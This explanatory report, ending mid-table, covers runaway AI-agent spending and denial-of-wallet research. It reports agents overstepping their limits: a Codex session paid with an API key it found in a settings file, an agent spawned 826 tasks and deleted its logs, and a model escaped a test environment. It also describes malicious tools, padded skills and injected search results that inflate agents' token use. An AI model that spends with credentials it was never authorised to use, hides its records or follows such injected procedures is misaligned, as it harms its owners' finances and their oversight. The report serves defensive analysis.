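Alerts on actions need care too. The DN42 operator could have asked for a message about every new server, because the job should have needed only one. If the operator had received that message and removed the first set of servers within 15 minutes, those servers would have cost less than $3. A working chatbot calls models all day, so an alert on every call would soon become useless. A better alert for the agency would have gone off when someone called any model other than Haiku.

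AWS can also watch for unusual charges to a single service, which should reveal a sudden rise in Bedrock use sooner than watching the account's total would. But AWS bills Bedrock model use as purchases from its Marketplace, its shop for other companies' products, so a customer who watches only the Bedrock category could miss the charges. The Register's *Bedrock and a hard place*, about a customer who received a $30,000 invoice after using Claude, quotes the cloud-cost consultant Corey Quinn calling this billing method "unintuitive".

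After the incident, the operator planned to give a new agent a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* calls this the wrong lesson and argues that a person should supervise the spending. But the restricted key is more dependable because it works while the person is asleep. The scanning limit would mainly protect DN42's members rather than the operator's budget, since idle servers cost money too.

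The same post recommends a dollar cap in the agent's own software, such as the one in Claude Code. That would limit spending on the model but not on the servers the agent rents. Kelly argues that a company should instead send the agent's requests through a gateway that checks each action before it happens and can refuse it or ask a person to approve it. Waxell sells such a gateway, but Kelly acknowledges that an agent that still has its own AWS credentials can avoid the check by contacting AWS directly.

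## A coding agent that paid with a key it found

In July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex spent about $453 in a day with a key that its user had stored for a different program, whereas the DN42 agent had used a key that its operator gave it. The user, a developer who posts on OpenAI's forum as dev112, describes the incident in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026). This is one person's account, but dev112 documents it well with passages from the agent's transcript and figures from OpenAI's billing records.

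### Two ways to pay for the same models

OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* lists monthly plans, such as Pro from $100, and a separate option to use Codex with an API key. A subscriber can use Codex up to a limit at no extra cost, and then has to wait or buy more credits. OpenAI bills API key use separately, so a subscriber who has reached the limit can still run up charges with a key.

dev112 had a large collection of images and videos to analyse, and divided the work among ten Codex sessions on a ChatGPT subscription. Each session had written instructions to keep working until it had finished its batch. One of them, which dev112 calls s07, reached the subscription limit, and Codex displayed a message telling the user to buy credits or try again on 25 July.

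But s07 had also written several Python scripts that sent the work straight to OpenAI's API. The scripts read an API key from a file called .env, which held the settings for dev112's app. The file was in the project's main folder, a few levels above the one where s07 was working.

On 19 July, the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, of which 56.3 million were input. The average request cost about 24 cents. dev112 had set the account to top up automatically from a card, and it did so three times during the incident, for a total of $329.25. Without these payments, the scripts might have stopped when the balance ran out. The account's total for July was $812.47, above the $600 limit dev112 had set.

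The full cost was higher than $453, because the scripts could use Google's Gemini models as well as OpenAI's. The same .env file held a Gemini key, and charges on it rose sharply at the same time. dev112 can't say how much of the increase the agent caused, because the app was using the Gemini key too.

### Did the limit come first?

According to dev112, the agent reached its subscription limit and then wrote the scripts. The line numbers in the transcript suggest the opposite order. Code for the first script appears in lines 1 to 17, and by line 1,100 the agent is waiting for replies from the API. The limit message appears at the end, around line 4,434. Codex also needs its own model to write code, so a session with no subscription allowance left should not have been able to write the scripts.

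The saved transcript begins partway through the first script, so an earlier limit message could be missing. But the agent may have chosen the API before it reached any limit. One part of the job had 1,367 items, and a script is a sensible way to process that many.

The order matters for prevention, although dev112 had not agreed to pay in either case. If the agent wrote the scripts to get around a limit, OpenAI could try to make it stop and ask when it reaches the limit. If the agent wrote the scripts first, asking at the limit would have been too late.

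The agent was careful with other parts of the job. It checked that it could find OpenAI's server and sent six trial requests. While it waited for the replies, it wrote a 612-line script for the videos. The script would not start until an earlier set of results was complete, and it would not overwrite existing files. In the passages dev112 quotes, the agent never mentions what the requests will cost.

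### Why Codex's log missed the calls

When an agent runs a script, the operating system starts a separate process, a running program with its own memory and network connections. Codex only ran a few scripts in Python, and Python read the key and contacted the API. Codex logs the requests it makes to its own model, but the scripts' calls never passed through Codex.

dev112 searched the log and found only subscription traffic. In a later reply, however, dev112 wrote that the log from the time of the incident had already been lost, so the search may not prove much. OpenAI's support staff gave the explanation firmer backing. They wrote that if Codex runs local scripts that read an API key and call the API, OpenAI bills those calls as API use, separately from the subscription. That confirms how the billing works, but the evidence that an agent wrote these particular scripts is dev112's transcript.

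The agent wrote in the transcript, in Korean, that it was waiting for API responses. Someone who read that line and knew about the two kinds of billing could have stopped the scripts, but dev112 had set up the sessions to run on their own.

dev112 eventually found the charges on OpenAI's billing page. OpenAI can also log the individual requests made with a customer's keys, but dev112 had not turned this on, and it does not work retrospectively. When support asked for examples of the requests, dev112 had none to send.

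### What the instructions left out

The written instructions listed things the agent must not do, including using the ChatGPT website. The list did not mention the metered API, because dev112 had no plan to use it and never thought to forbid it. The agent therefore broke no explicit rule. By banning one route to OpenAI's models, the list may even have made the others look acceptable.

The instruction to keep working until the batch was complete pushed the agent towards using the API. With the subscription alone, s07 could not have continued before 25 July unless someone bought more credits.

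dev112 now tells agents not to use metered APIs or make any other paid call, and to save their progress and stop if they reach a usage limit. That rule would have covered this incident, and it also covers kinds of spending that dev112 hasn't thought of. But it works only if the agent realises that a call costs money, and a key in a settings file has no price attached.

### Two refusals and a review

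dev112 asked both companies for compensation. OpenAI's first reply explained the billing and asked for invoice numbers and request details. Before dev112 could send them, a support specialist closed the case without compensation, citing the terms of use. Google refused as well.

dev112 then sent OpenAI a second complaint with invoices, usage records and parts of the transcript. OpenAI's email system directed dev112 to a chat assistant, which would not pass the conversation to a person. After the forum post attracted attention, an OpenAI employee apologised and said that the company was reviewing the case. OpenAI then closed the discussion without giving an outcome.

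### Holding a key and having permission

One participant in the discussion wrote that "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost". dev112 called this a better summary than anything in the original post.

A key lets a program spend money whether or not the account holder has agreed to that spending. dev112 had agreed to let the app spend money with its key and to let Codex analyse images using the subscription, but had not agreed to let Codex use the app's key for this. OpenAI could not tell that the scripts lacked permission, because they used the same key as the app.

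People usually understand this distinction without a written rule. An employee who has to finish a job by Friday and finds a company credit card in a drawer does not normally assume they can use it to pay for help. They would ask first, even though the card would work and nobody has forbidden using it.

Computer security researchers have studied this gap for decades. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". Its example is file permissions in Unix operating systems. When a program asks to open a file, the operating system checks which user account the program is running under. The program does not have to present a credential or state a purpose. Miller and colleagues compare this to a door that opens automatically for anyone it recognises.

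The agent could read .env because of ambient authority. It was apparently running under dev112's account, so the operating system automatically let it open the same files as dev112. The API call, by contrast, required the script to choose a key and present it, and .env contained one that could be used to pay for the call.

The app and the agent both ran under the user account dev112. Many operating systems give permissions to user accounts rather than to individual running programs, so they can't easily let the app read a file while keeping the agent out. One forum participant suggested giving each agent its own account, with permission to open only the files it needs. That would have kept s07 away from the key.

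Miller and colleagues prefer systems built on capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies something and gives its holder the right to use it. An API key shares some of these properties, but it is ordinary text. In most capability systems, a program cannot pass on a capability simply by writing it into a file, because the operating system keeps capabilities separate from data. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two approaches are fundamentally different.

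Miller and colleagues also describe a go-between that an owner can switch off to withdraw a program's access. It is much like the proxies that keep API keys away from agents.

### The confused deputy

The best-known example of a program using the wrong authority also involved billing. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it stored usage statistics there. The same folder held Tymshare's billing records.

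Customers could choose the file where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The compiler was allowed to write to the folder containing that file, so it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

Hardy explains that the compiler had permission from the customer to write to the customer's files and from Tymshare to write to the system folder. It had no way to specify which permission it was using for which job. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

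The Codex session also had authority from two sources. dev112 had given it the subscription for the image job, and the .env file gave it the app's ability to spend. It did the image job with the app's key. But Miller and colleagues define a confused deputy as a program manipulated into misusing its authority, and nobody manipulated s07. Hardy's compiler also followed a customer's instruction literally, whereas the agent wrote the scripts that used the wrong key. The case therefore fits Hardy's diagnosis better than the strict definition.

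Hardy considered making the compiler refuse to write to the billing file. He rejected the idea because the folder held other sensitive files, and someone would have needed to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. A list of forbidden services in an agent's instructions has the same weakness.

Tymshare first changed its system so that the compiler could state whose authority it was using. If the compiler had asked to write to the billing file on the customer's authority, the system would have refused. An API could work similarly if each request identified its job and the provider checked that the key covered it. But Tymshare soon found that some programs needed more than two kinds of authority, and the system became hard to extend. Hardy concluded that it was better to give the compiler a capability for each file it needed. For a coding agent, the closest equivalent is a credential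 that can pay only for the current task, with no access to other keys.

Hardy also points out that the compiler's code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when they later gave the compiler permission to write in the system folder. Similarly, the .env file was a normal place to keep the app's key until dev112 started running an agent in the same project.

### Was the model, the user or the product at fault?

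The model made a poor choice. It could have asked dev112 before using the key, and the job could have waited for an answer. Another forum participant described a model that replaced Google Maps images with a provincial government's data without asking, apparently because Google's terms do not allow machine learning. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes individual cases but does not give a rate. In most of those cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, sometimes to reach data behind a fee.

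dev112 compares the incident with one on 11 July, when GPT-5.6 Sol, the model s07 was using, and an unreleased model escaped from an OpenAI test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit security flaws, so they had been working on a very different kind of task. The comparison is reasonable only in the narrow sense that both incidents involved a model using something it could reach in order to achieve a goal.

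But developers often want an agent to find another way when something fails. A participant gave the example of an agent that tries a second method of connecting to GitHub when the first fails. dev112 wants Codex to do this too, and notes that none of those methods costs money. Training a model to stop at every obstacle would make it much less useful. It needs to detect when another method would cost the user money, which can be hard to tell from a few lines of code.

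Other participants blamed dev112. One said the agent had in effect taken a house key from under the doormat because it was asked to wash the dishes. dev112 accepted responsibility for the setup, which combined live keys, an open-ended goal and little supervision. A separate key for the app that worked only from the app's server would have prevented the charges if the scripts had tried to use it from dev112's own computer. dev112 doesn't say what limits Codex had on running commands or using the network, but would deserve more of the blame for turning off a protection that would have blocked the scripts.

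The mistake was still easy to make. Developers commonly keep keys in .env files, and a coding agent has to work in the project folder to be useful. dev112 had mainly used Claude Code before, and says it had always either asked before spending money or found a free method. After years of that, dev112 assumed Codex would do the same.

According to dev112, Codex stopped at the subscription limit and let the user choose whether to wait or pay. Nobody chose to pay, but the scripts made their calls without going through that choice. A participant suggested that Codex ask for approval of a fixed amount before it moves to metered use, but dev112 pointed out that a prompt in Codex would not stop a separate program that could read the key. Codex would also have to block that program's network access or keep it from reading the key file.

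OpenAI was paid for work that its own subscription limit would have stopped, so dev112 briefly wondered whether this was deliberate, but did not believe it was. The scripts were equally set up to pay Google, which supports that conclusion.

The lack of control over the key is the most useful explanation, because it suggests a remedy that does not depend on a model's judgement or a user's memory. If s07 had been unable to read the key, or if the key had worked only from the app's server, the agent could have made the same choice without costing dev112 anything.

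### How coding agents handle the step to paid use

OpenAI designed Codex's own payment system to make this step smoother. *Beyond rate limits* explains that users dislike being told to come back later, but that charging for everything from the start discourages people from trying a product. OpenAI therefore combined a usage limit with credits that users can buy to continue. It checks the limit in real time because delayed billing alone could let users spend more than they had.

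Anthropic has used a similar arrangement for automated work with Claude Code. Subscribers get a monthly credit, worth $20 on the $20 plan. Once they have used it, Anthropic refuses further requests unless they have turned on extra billing at API prices. Users decide in advance whether to pay for more, so an agent working overnight does not have to judge whether an instruction to keep going permits extra spending.

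Both arrangements control how the agent pays for its own model, but they can't stop a script from paying with a different key. dev112's good experience with Claude Code is also weak evidence that Claude would have left the key alone. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as having seen "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" (credentials) in internal tests of Claude Opus 4.6. dev112 now advises developers switching to a new agent to assume nothing about how it handles money until they have watched it work.

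## Loops and multiplying sub-agents

An agent can run up a large bill with its own key while doing the task its owner gave it. It may repeat a step that can never succeed, or start sub-agents that start more sub-agents.

### A corrupted value in a ledger

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). A global financial-services firm used an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted null, the value that databases use for an empty field, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then repeatedly tried to correct the record, making more than 15,000 expensive API calls and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges in less than an hour. The agent could also write directly to the firm's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

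cost per call ≈ $50,000 ÷ 15,000 ≈ $3.33

calls per second ≈ 15,000 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 4.2

At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, $3.33 buys about 417,000 tokens of input. An agent that waited for each reply could hardly send four requests that large every second, so the agent probably made many calls at once, or some of its calls went to expensive services other than a model.

The $50,000 figure is fairly well supported, because Mandiant draws on its own field observations and describes the sum as charges, not as an estimate. But the firm that was charged is unnamed, and no public invoice shows which services it paid for or whether it later got a refund. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) also relies on Mandiant, so the press coverage adds no independent evidence.

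Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem, because nobody attacked the agent. Ordinary testing might have caught it, though. Programmers often test how a program handles damaged records, and the firm could have done the same with its agent.

### Why later steps cost more

An agent normally sends the model the whole history of its task with each request. If every step adds k tokens to that history, the total input over n steps is:

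total input = k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

For a long task, the total is roughly kn² ÷ 2, so doubling the number of steps about quadruples it. The DN42 agent's duplicated servers followed the same pattern.

Caching makes the old part of the history cheaper to read. The agent then pays the full price only for the k new tokens in each step:

cost = full price × kn + cached price × k × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

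The table uses 2,000 new tokens per step and Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for cached input. It leaves out the cost of the model's output and any fee for storing text in the cache.

| Steps | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.88 | $0.18 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $80.80 | $3.58 |

Ten times as many steps cost 92 times as much without caching and 20 times as much with it. Caching saves a lot of money, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps. After 81 steps, the agent in this example has spent more on rereading old text than on reading new text. Amplifying's list of subscription plans shows that Codex charges a tenth of the full price for cached input to GPT-5.5, compared with a fortieth for Fable 5.2. At a tenth, the agent's spending on rereading would overtake its spending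 on new text after 21 steps.

The history can't grow forever, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Near that limit, the agent's program usually compacts the history by replacing it with a summary. A higher limit lets the history grow longer, which can make each step more expensive. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI lowered Codex's limit for GPT-5.6 Sol from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens after the higher limit had side effects on billing and usage.

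An agent waiting for a slow job can reread its long history every time it checks whether the job has finished. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines this problem in Codex's goal mode, which restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn. Each check sends the model hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the company's archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of all input tokens.

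The program around the model can also get stuck. *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes how a user asked Codex to generate images on 29 July. Over about 20 hours, Codex made around 25,660 model calls without finishing any images. One session started 76 times, and some sessions compacted their history 13 or 14 times within a minute. The user suspects that the Codex app was caught in a cycle of restarting and compacting.

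### 826 tasks from one request

Sub-agents can make spending grow faster still. If each agent starts b others, and this continues to depth d, the deepest level contains bᵈ agents. The total number of sub-agents is:

b + b² + … + bᵈ

With nine sub-agents per agent and three levels, that gives 9 + 81 + 729 = 819. A fourth level would add another 6,561.

A Codex user reported a case of about this size. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, writes that on 10 July the user asked Codex to check the interface of one part of a product. Codex started 826 child tasks without asking, and they spread into server software, login systems, audits and release work. It also switched from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in "ultra" mode, which OpenAI designed to use sub-agents for complex work. If each agent started nine others, three levels would produce 819 tasks, but Cross doesn't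 say how many levels there were, and a single agent could have started all 826.

Sub-agents are especially expensive if they inherit a long history. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user explains that Codex gives each sub-agent its parent's full history by default. Suppose that history contains 200,000 tokens and that cached input costs $0.50 per million. If 819 sub-agents take one step each, rereading it costs:

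819 × 200,000 × $0.50 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $82

After 100 steps each, the cost is about $8,200, even if the history gets no longer.

A much smaller group of sub-agents can also use most of a task's tokens. rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* describes a prompt that kept Claude Code working for 23 hours. In that run, 22 long-lived sub-agents used 2.34 billion tokens, about two thirds of the total.

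OpenAI has acknowledged faults in Codex that make the user's story more plausible. In June, it found that Codex was creating extra sub-tasks by splitting tasks incorrectly and repeatedly retrying work in the background, according to Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026). OpenAI reset users' allowances twice within 48 hours. Latent Space reports that OpenAI later fixed "overactive multi-agent behavior" with GPT-5.6 Sol at high settings. The model's judgement may therefore have been only part of the problem in July.

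### Where the $78,000 figure comes from

The $78,000 appears to be an estimate based on list prices. Cross calls the sum "estimated" but also writes as if the user was charged that amount, and cites no invoice. The main evidence is a set of token counters on the user's computer, which recorded 147.9 billion tokens for 104 of the tasks.

Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol Rewrote Its Own Inference Stack*, gives Sol's price as $5 per million input tokens. The developer Schmalbach notes that OpenAI lists the same token prices for Sol as for GPT-5.5, so cached input should cost about $0.50. If nearly all the tokens were input, their value would be:

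all cached: 147,900 million × $0.50 per million = $73,950

none cached: 147,900 million × $5 per million = $739,500

The cached figure is close enough to $78,000 to suggest that the user, or someone helping, multiplied the counters by a list price. But it covers only 104 tasks. The other 722 would have cost about $4,000 in total, or less than $6 each, compared with $711 for each of the 104. Either those 104 tasks were very unusual or the estimate omits most of the others.

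Token counters can also mislead. *GPT-5.6* first described the 9.31 billion tokens in the logs as "billed tokens", then withdrew the phrase because 97.9% were cached repeats. At Sol's input prices, the tokens would cost about $5,500, compared with $46,600 if they had all been new input. Another forum post, also titled *Gpt-5.6*, reports that a counter showed about nine times as much output as the model had generated, but says OpenAI billed the higher number.

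Cross doesn't explain how the user paid. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* estimates that a $200 monthly Codex subscription provides $5,000 to $6,000 worth of use at API prices. On that estimate, $78,000 would be 13 to 16 months of use, so one subscription could not have covered it. Unless the counters were wrong, the user must have had another way to pay, such as an API key or extra credits.

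An invoice would establish the amount, but it might not show what Codex did. Cross reports that the agent deleted most of its logs and that the roughly 2,550 older threads recovered from the computer contained only metadata. Cross also attributes the behaviour to an "alpha build of GPT-5.5", but the alpha version number belongs to the Codex program, not the model.

### Heavy use that someone wanted

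Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, used a large number of tokens on purpose. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that his account showed charges of $1,305,088.81 for 30 days. He was running about 100 copies of Codex, which made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens to review code, look for security flaws, remove duplicate bug reports and write fixes.

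OpenAI, where Steinberger works, covered the bill as a research expense, so the sum better reflects what an outside customer might have paid than what the work cost OpenAI. Steinberger said much of the bill came from Fast Mode, a quicker and more expensive way to run Codex, and that the same work would have cost about $300,000 without it.

The bill averaged about $1,813 an hour, slightly more than the $1,715 an hour that thieves charged to the Mexican software firm. An alarm based only on the rate of spending could not distinguish that theft from Steinberger's case, in which he had chosen to run the agents and OpenAI had agreed to pay.

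Normal use can also rise quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use at API prices. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) puts the heaviest users' spending at more than $7,000 a day. If use doubles every month, an alarm set at twice last month's spending will soon go off even though nothing is wrong.

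Comparing spending with finished work is more informative. The user whose images never appeared had run Codex jobs with more calls earlier in July, and those had finished normally. The failed job stood out because it made 25,660 calls and produced nothing.

### Rules that stop an agent

The simplest rule is a step limit, under which the program that runs the agent stops making calls after a fixed number. Churchill suggests that a limit could have stopped the ledger agent at about its 200th call, after it had spent roughly $667. The program has to enforce the limit because an agent that is already malfunctioning may not follow a written instruction to stop.

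Limits are hard to set because some useful tasks are very long. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports that Codex regularly works on one task for more than six hours, often while people are asleep. A six-hour limit would interrupt some of that work, but it would still have let the ledger agent spend about $300,000 at the rate it was going. The number of steps is also a poor measure of cost, since later steps reread more text. A token limit would track spending more closely.

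A depth limit caps the number of generations of sub-agents. In the example with nine sub-agents per agent, a limit of one generation allows nine sub-agents, and a limit of two allows 90 in total. But a depth limit does not stop one agent from starting 826 sub-agents directly, so the owner also needs to limit the total number or make all the sub-agents share one budget.

Codex has a setting that limits how many sub-agents can be open at once. The limit slows spending and gives the owner more time to notice it, but Codex could still work through 826 tasks two at a time. The limit can also block useful work. In *Sub Agent Limit Bug*, forum users who had reached the limit wondered whether idle sub-agents they could no longer see still counted toward it.

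Another approach is to look for repeated failure. Retrying makes sense when the fault may be temporary, such as a busy server. If each attempt had an even chance of success, ten failures in a row would be unlikely:

(1 ÷ 2)¹⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,024

So after ten failures, the fault is probably permanent. Ten calls would have cost the financial firm about $33. The program must count every failure on the same record, not just repeats of an identical request, because an agent may try a slightly different correction each time.

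This rule would have missed the image job, because the logs contained no errors from the image generator and no warnings about usage limits. For a job like that, the program can count the calls since the agent last finished something. The owner has to define what counts as finished, which is easy for images but hard for an agent investigating an obscure bug. Such an agent may make hundreds of calls before it has anything to show. An attacker who wants to waste the owner's money could also get around this check by giving an agent endless small tasks that it does complete.

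All of these rules will sometimes stop an agent that would have succeeded. If a company runs 1,000 sound tasks a day and 1% of them exceed its limit, it will interrupt ten of them every day. If the agents then have to start again from the beginning, the company pays for the early steps twice. Saving an agent's progress before stopping it avoids most of that waste, because a person can review the work and let the agent continue. The ledger agent might not have needed to stop, since it could have left the corrupted record for an accountant and gone on to the next one.

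## Experiments that make agents waste money

An attacker can cause runaway spending without stealing a key or breaking into the owner's computer. In several experiments published in 2026, researchers gave agents a misleading tool or set of instructions. The agents ran up much larger bills but usually still finished their tasks.

### From cloud functions to AI agents

Denial of wallet takes its name from denial of service, in which an attacker sends a website so many requests that ordinary visitors can't use it. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined the newer attack as "forced financial exhaustion". The paper is about serverless computing, in which customers pay for each use of a small program such as an AWS Lambda function. If an attacker floods such a program with requests, the cloud company starts more copies of it to keep up, so the website stays online and its owner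 is charged for the extra use.

The idea of a denial of wallet attack is older than the term. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2011 on fraudulent use of cloud resources. The attack is hard to detect with ordinary monitoring because the victim's service often keeps performing normally, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025).

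An attacker can trigger dozens of model calls with a single request to an AI agent, because the agent decides whether to continue.

OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, treats denial of wallet as part of a broader risk called unbounded consumption. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* uses the term for applications that let people run a model excessively and without control. The category also includes attacks that crash an application or copy a model by collecting large numbers of its answers.

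Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list to sixth in 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new entry focuses on how cheaply an attacker can trigger expensive computation. It also mentions stolen credentials, so LLMjacking belongs in the category. OWASP based three quarters of the ranking on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on recorded incidents, so the ranking doesn't measure how often these attacks happen.

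### A misleading tool and a padded skill

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered tools that agents call through MCP. The altered tools made the agent write long, useless text over several rounds of an invented procedure before they returned the correct result. The researchers did not change the user's request, the agent or the model.

The researchers tested six models on two sets of requests, 464 in total, in a simulated agent, and compared each model's results with its results using the original tools. On one set, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per request instead of 87, or 658 times as many. This was the largest ratio among the 12 combinations of model and request set, and the smallest was about 66. Depending on the combination, the attack worked and the agent still completed its task in 76% to 96% of cases. With the original tools, the agents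 completed 84% to 100% of their tasks.

The paper describes the 658-fold increase as a rise in cost, but the figure is for output tokens, which rose from 87 to 57,255. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, the cost would rise from about a third of a cent to $2.29, so an attacker would have to affect many requests to cause a serious loss.

An attacker can also hide extra work in an add-on skill that people download for their agents. Zheng and Chen tested this in *SkillBloat* (2026) with 50 real skills for coding agents, each paired with one task. A model rewrote every skill to include unnecessary work, such as repeated quality checks. It tried 15 kinds of extra work, then made five more versions based on how the agent had behaved.

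Zheng and Chen tested Claude Code with two GLM models and Codex with two GPT models. They kept the most expensive result for each task and compared it with the average of three runs using the original skill. Total token use rose by an average of 5.42 times in the least affected set-up and 10.15 times in the most affected. The largest increase for a single task was 75.86 times.

In one example, Codex with GPT-5.5 had to sort the experiences in a meditation log into four categories. With the original skill, it ran three commands and edited no files. With the altered skill, it ran 28 commands and made ten file edits, and the estimated cost rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

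That task was unusually cheap to begin with. Across all the tasks, the estimated cost with GPT-5.5 rose about 3.5 times, from $133.34 to $464.31, or about $6.62 extra per task. The average increase in tokens for the same model was much higher, at 6.01 times, probably because a 20-cent task counts as much as a $10 task in that average. The dollar figures may be too high, because the estimate for the meditation task works only if almost all the input was charged at full price, without a discount for cached text.

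Choosing the most expensive of 20 attempts also makes the attack look stronger, because an agent's token use varies from run to run. But when Zheng and Chen reused ten of the altered skills on new inputs, without improving them further, the increases were on average 92% as large as before, so chance seems to explain little of the effect.

Some agents have weaknesses of their own that an attacker can exploit. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, presents AgentDoS, which automatically tries many inputs to find ways to exhaust an agent's resources. Zhang and colleagues report that AgentDoS found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. The count shows that such flaws are common, but it doesn't measure the bills they could cause. Exhausting an agent's resources may also crash it before it spends much money.

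### Old text on every new bill

At each step, an agent's owner pays again for every old tool result still in the agent's history. Zhang and colleagues call this stored text "persistent billable state". In their main scenario, an attacker gains control of the results from a document search service that the owner has already approved for the agent. The service returns a believable page with extra text and a suggestion to fetch the next page.

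The attacker needs no key and runs nothing on the owner's computer. Checking the tool's name and description doesn't help the owner, because neither has changed.

In a test with GPT-5.5, the extra text accumulated from call to call. The agent read three pages over four model calls. When the researchers padded only the first page with 400 tokens, each of the next three calls was just over 400 tokens longer than in a normal session. When they padded all three pages, those calls were 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens longer. The owner would therefore pay for 2,430 extra tokens, although the service had sent only about 1,200. The test had only eight sessions, and the researchers left two out of the token comparison because of unexplained jumps in the counts.

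The main experiment covered 243 sessions with six families of models, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Among the attacks with price data, the average session cost 82 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40. Ordinary sessions averaged 1.4 cents, though the agents in those sessions were doing a different task.

Most of this difference seems to come from attacks that kept the agent working longer. In a separate test, the researchers gave the attacked and ordinary sessions the same four steps. Two types of attack then raised the cost by only 19% to 31%. A third, which returned short results at first and longer ones later, had no effect on one provider's models and reduced the cost by 12% on another's.

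### Why the multipliers differ

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious skill in a working copy of Steinberger's agent, OpenClaw. The skill used an invented procedure much like the one in *Beyond Max Tokens*. An early version of the paper reported 6 to 7 times as many tokens as normal. The revised version covers three models and reports 2.74 to 16.40 times as many input tokens as normal.

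At list prices, the strongest version of the attack raised the cost of a request from 2 cents to 29 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.8 cents to 2.3 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cost rose from 19 cents to $1.01, and the agent failed to return the expected result.

These increases are far below 658 times, partly because OpenClaw lets a model run code. Gemini and DeepSeek wrote short scripts to produce the useless text instead of writing it all out themselves. An ordinary OpenClaw request also starts with a lot of text. With Gemini, it used 13,337 input tokens and 267 output tokens, so adding a given number of tokens produces a smaller multiplier than it would for a small request.

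The largest multiplier in any of these papers is 14,293, from Zhang and colleagues. It compares all the input in one session with the input in that session's first call:

multiplier = input in all calls ÷ input in the first call

A normal session with ten equally long calls would score 10. The record came from Mistral Large, whose normal sessions had a median score of about 24 because their later calls were longer than the first. The record is about 600 times that median.

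| Experiment | Multiplier | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 66 to 658 | Average output tokens, for each model and set of requests | The original tool |
| Zheng and Chen | 5.42 to 10.15 | Total tokens in the most expensive attack on each task, averaged over the tasks | The original skill |
| Zhang and colleagues, main experiment | Up to 14,293 | Input tokens in a whole session | The first call of the same session |
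| Zhang and colleagues, four-step test | 0.88 to 1.31 | Average cost in money | An ordinary session with the same number of steps |
| Dong and colleagues | 2.74 to 16.40 | Median input tokens | An ordinary request |

The experiments with real agents give the best idea of what an owner might lose, and they suggest a bill several times larger than normal. None of these four papers tested Claude Fable 5.2 or a GPT-6 model. In each pair of models that Zheng and Chen compared, the more advanced one was less affected but still used more than five times its normal number of tokens on average.

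### What filters look for

Many AI security tools look for harmful or suspicious text, which a denial-of-wallet attack may not contain. Some attacks use strange strings of characters, so Zhou and colleagues first tried a filter that scores how predictable text is to a language model. Text from the altered tools scored within the range of ordinary tool documentation, so the filter didn't detect it.

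The researchers also asked the agent's own model whether it should abandon the task, and gave the full record of each session to two models trained to recognise unsafe content. Each check flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The useless steps looked like a required part of the job, and the content was harmless. Checking the final answer would not help either, because it was usually correct.

Counting tokens would have exposed the most extreme cases, such as the use of 57,255 tokens for a request that normally needs 87. The altered skills would be harder to spot this way because their median increase was between 4 and 6 times, which an owner could easily attribute to a difficult task.

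Whether a person notices the waste depends partly on what the agent's program displays. Dong and colleagues point out that a chat window may show every tool call, while a terminal may show only a short progress message. An agent that runs on a schedule may show nothing until someone reads the logs or the bill.

### What limits cost in unfinished work

A token limit works even if nobody detects the attack. Zheng and Chen repeated their strongest attacks with the agent's output limited to twice what the task normally needed.

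| Agent and model | Token increase without limit | Token increase with limit | Tasks completed without limit | Tasks completed with limit |
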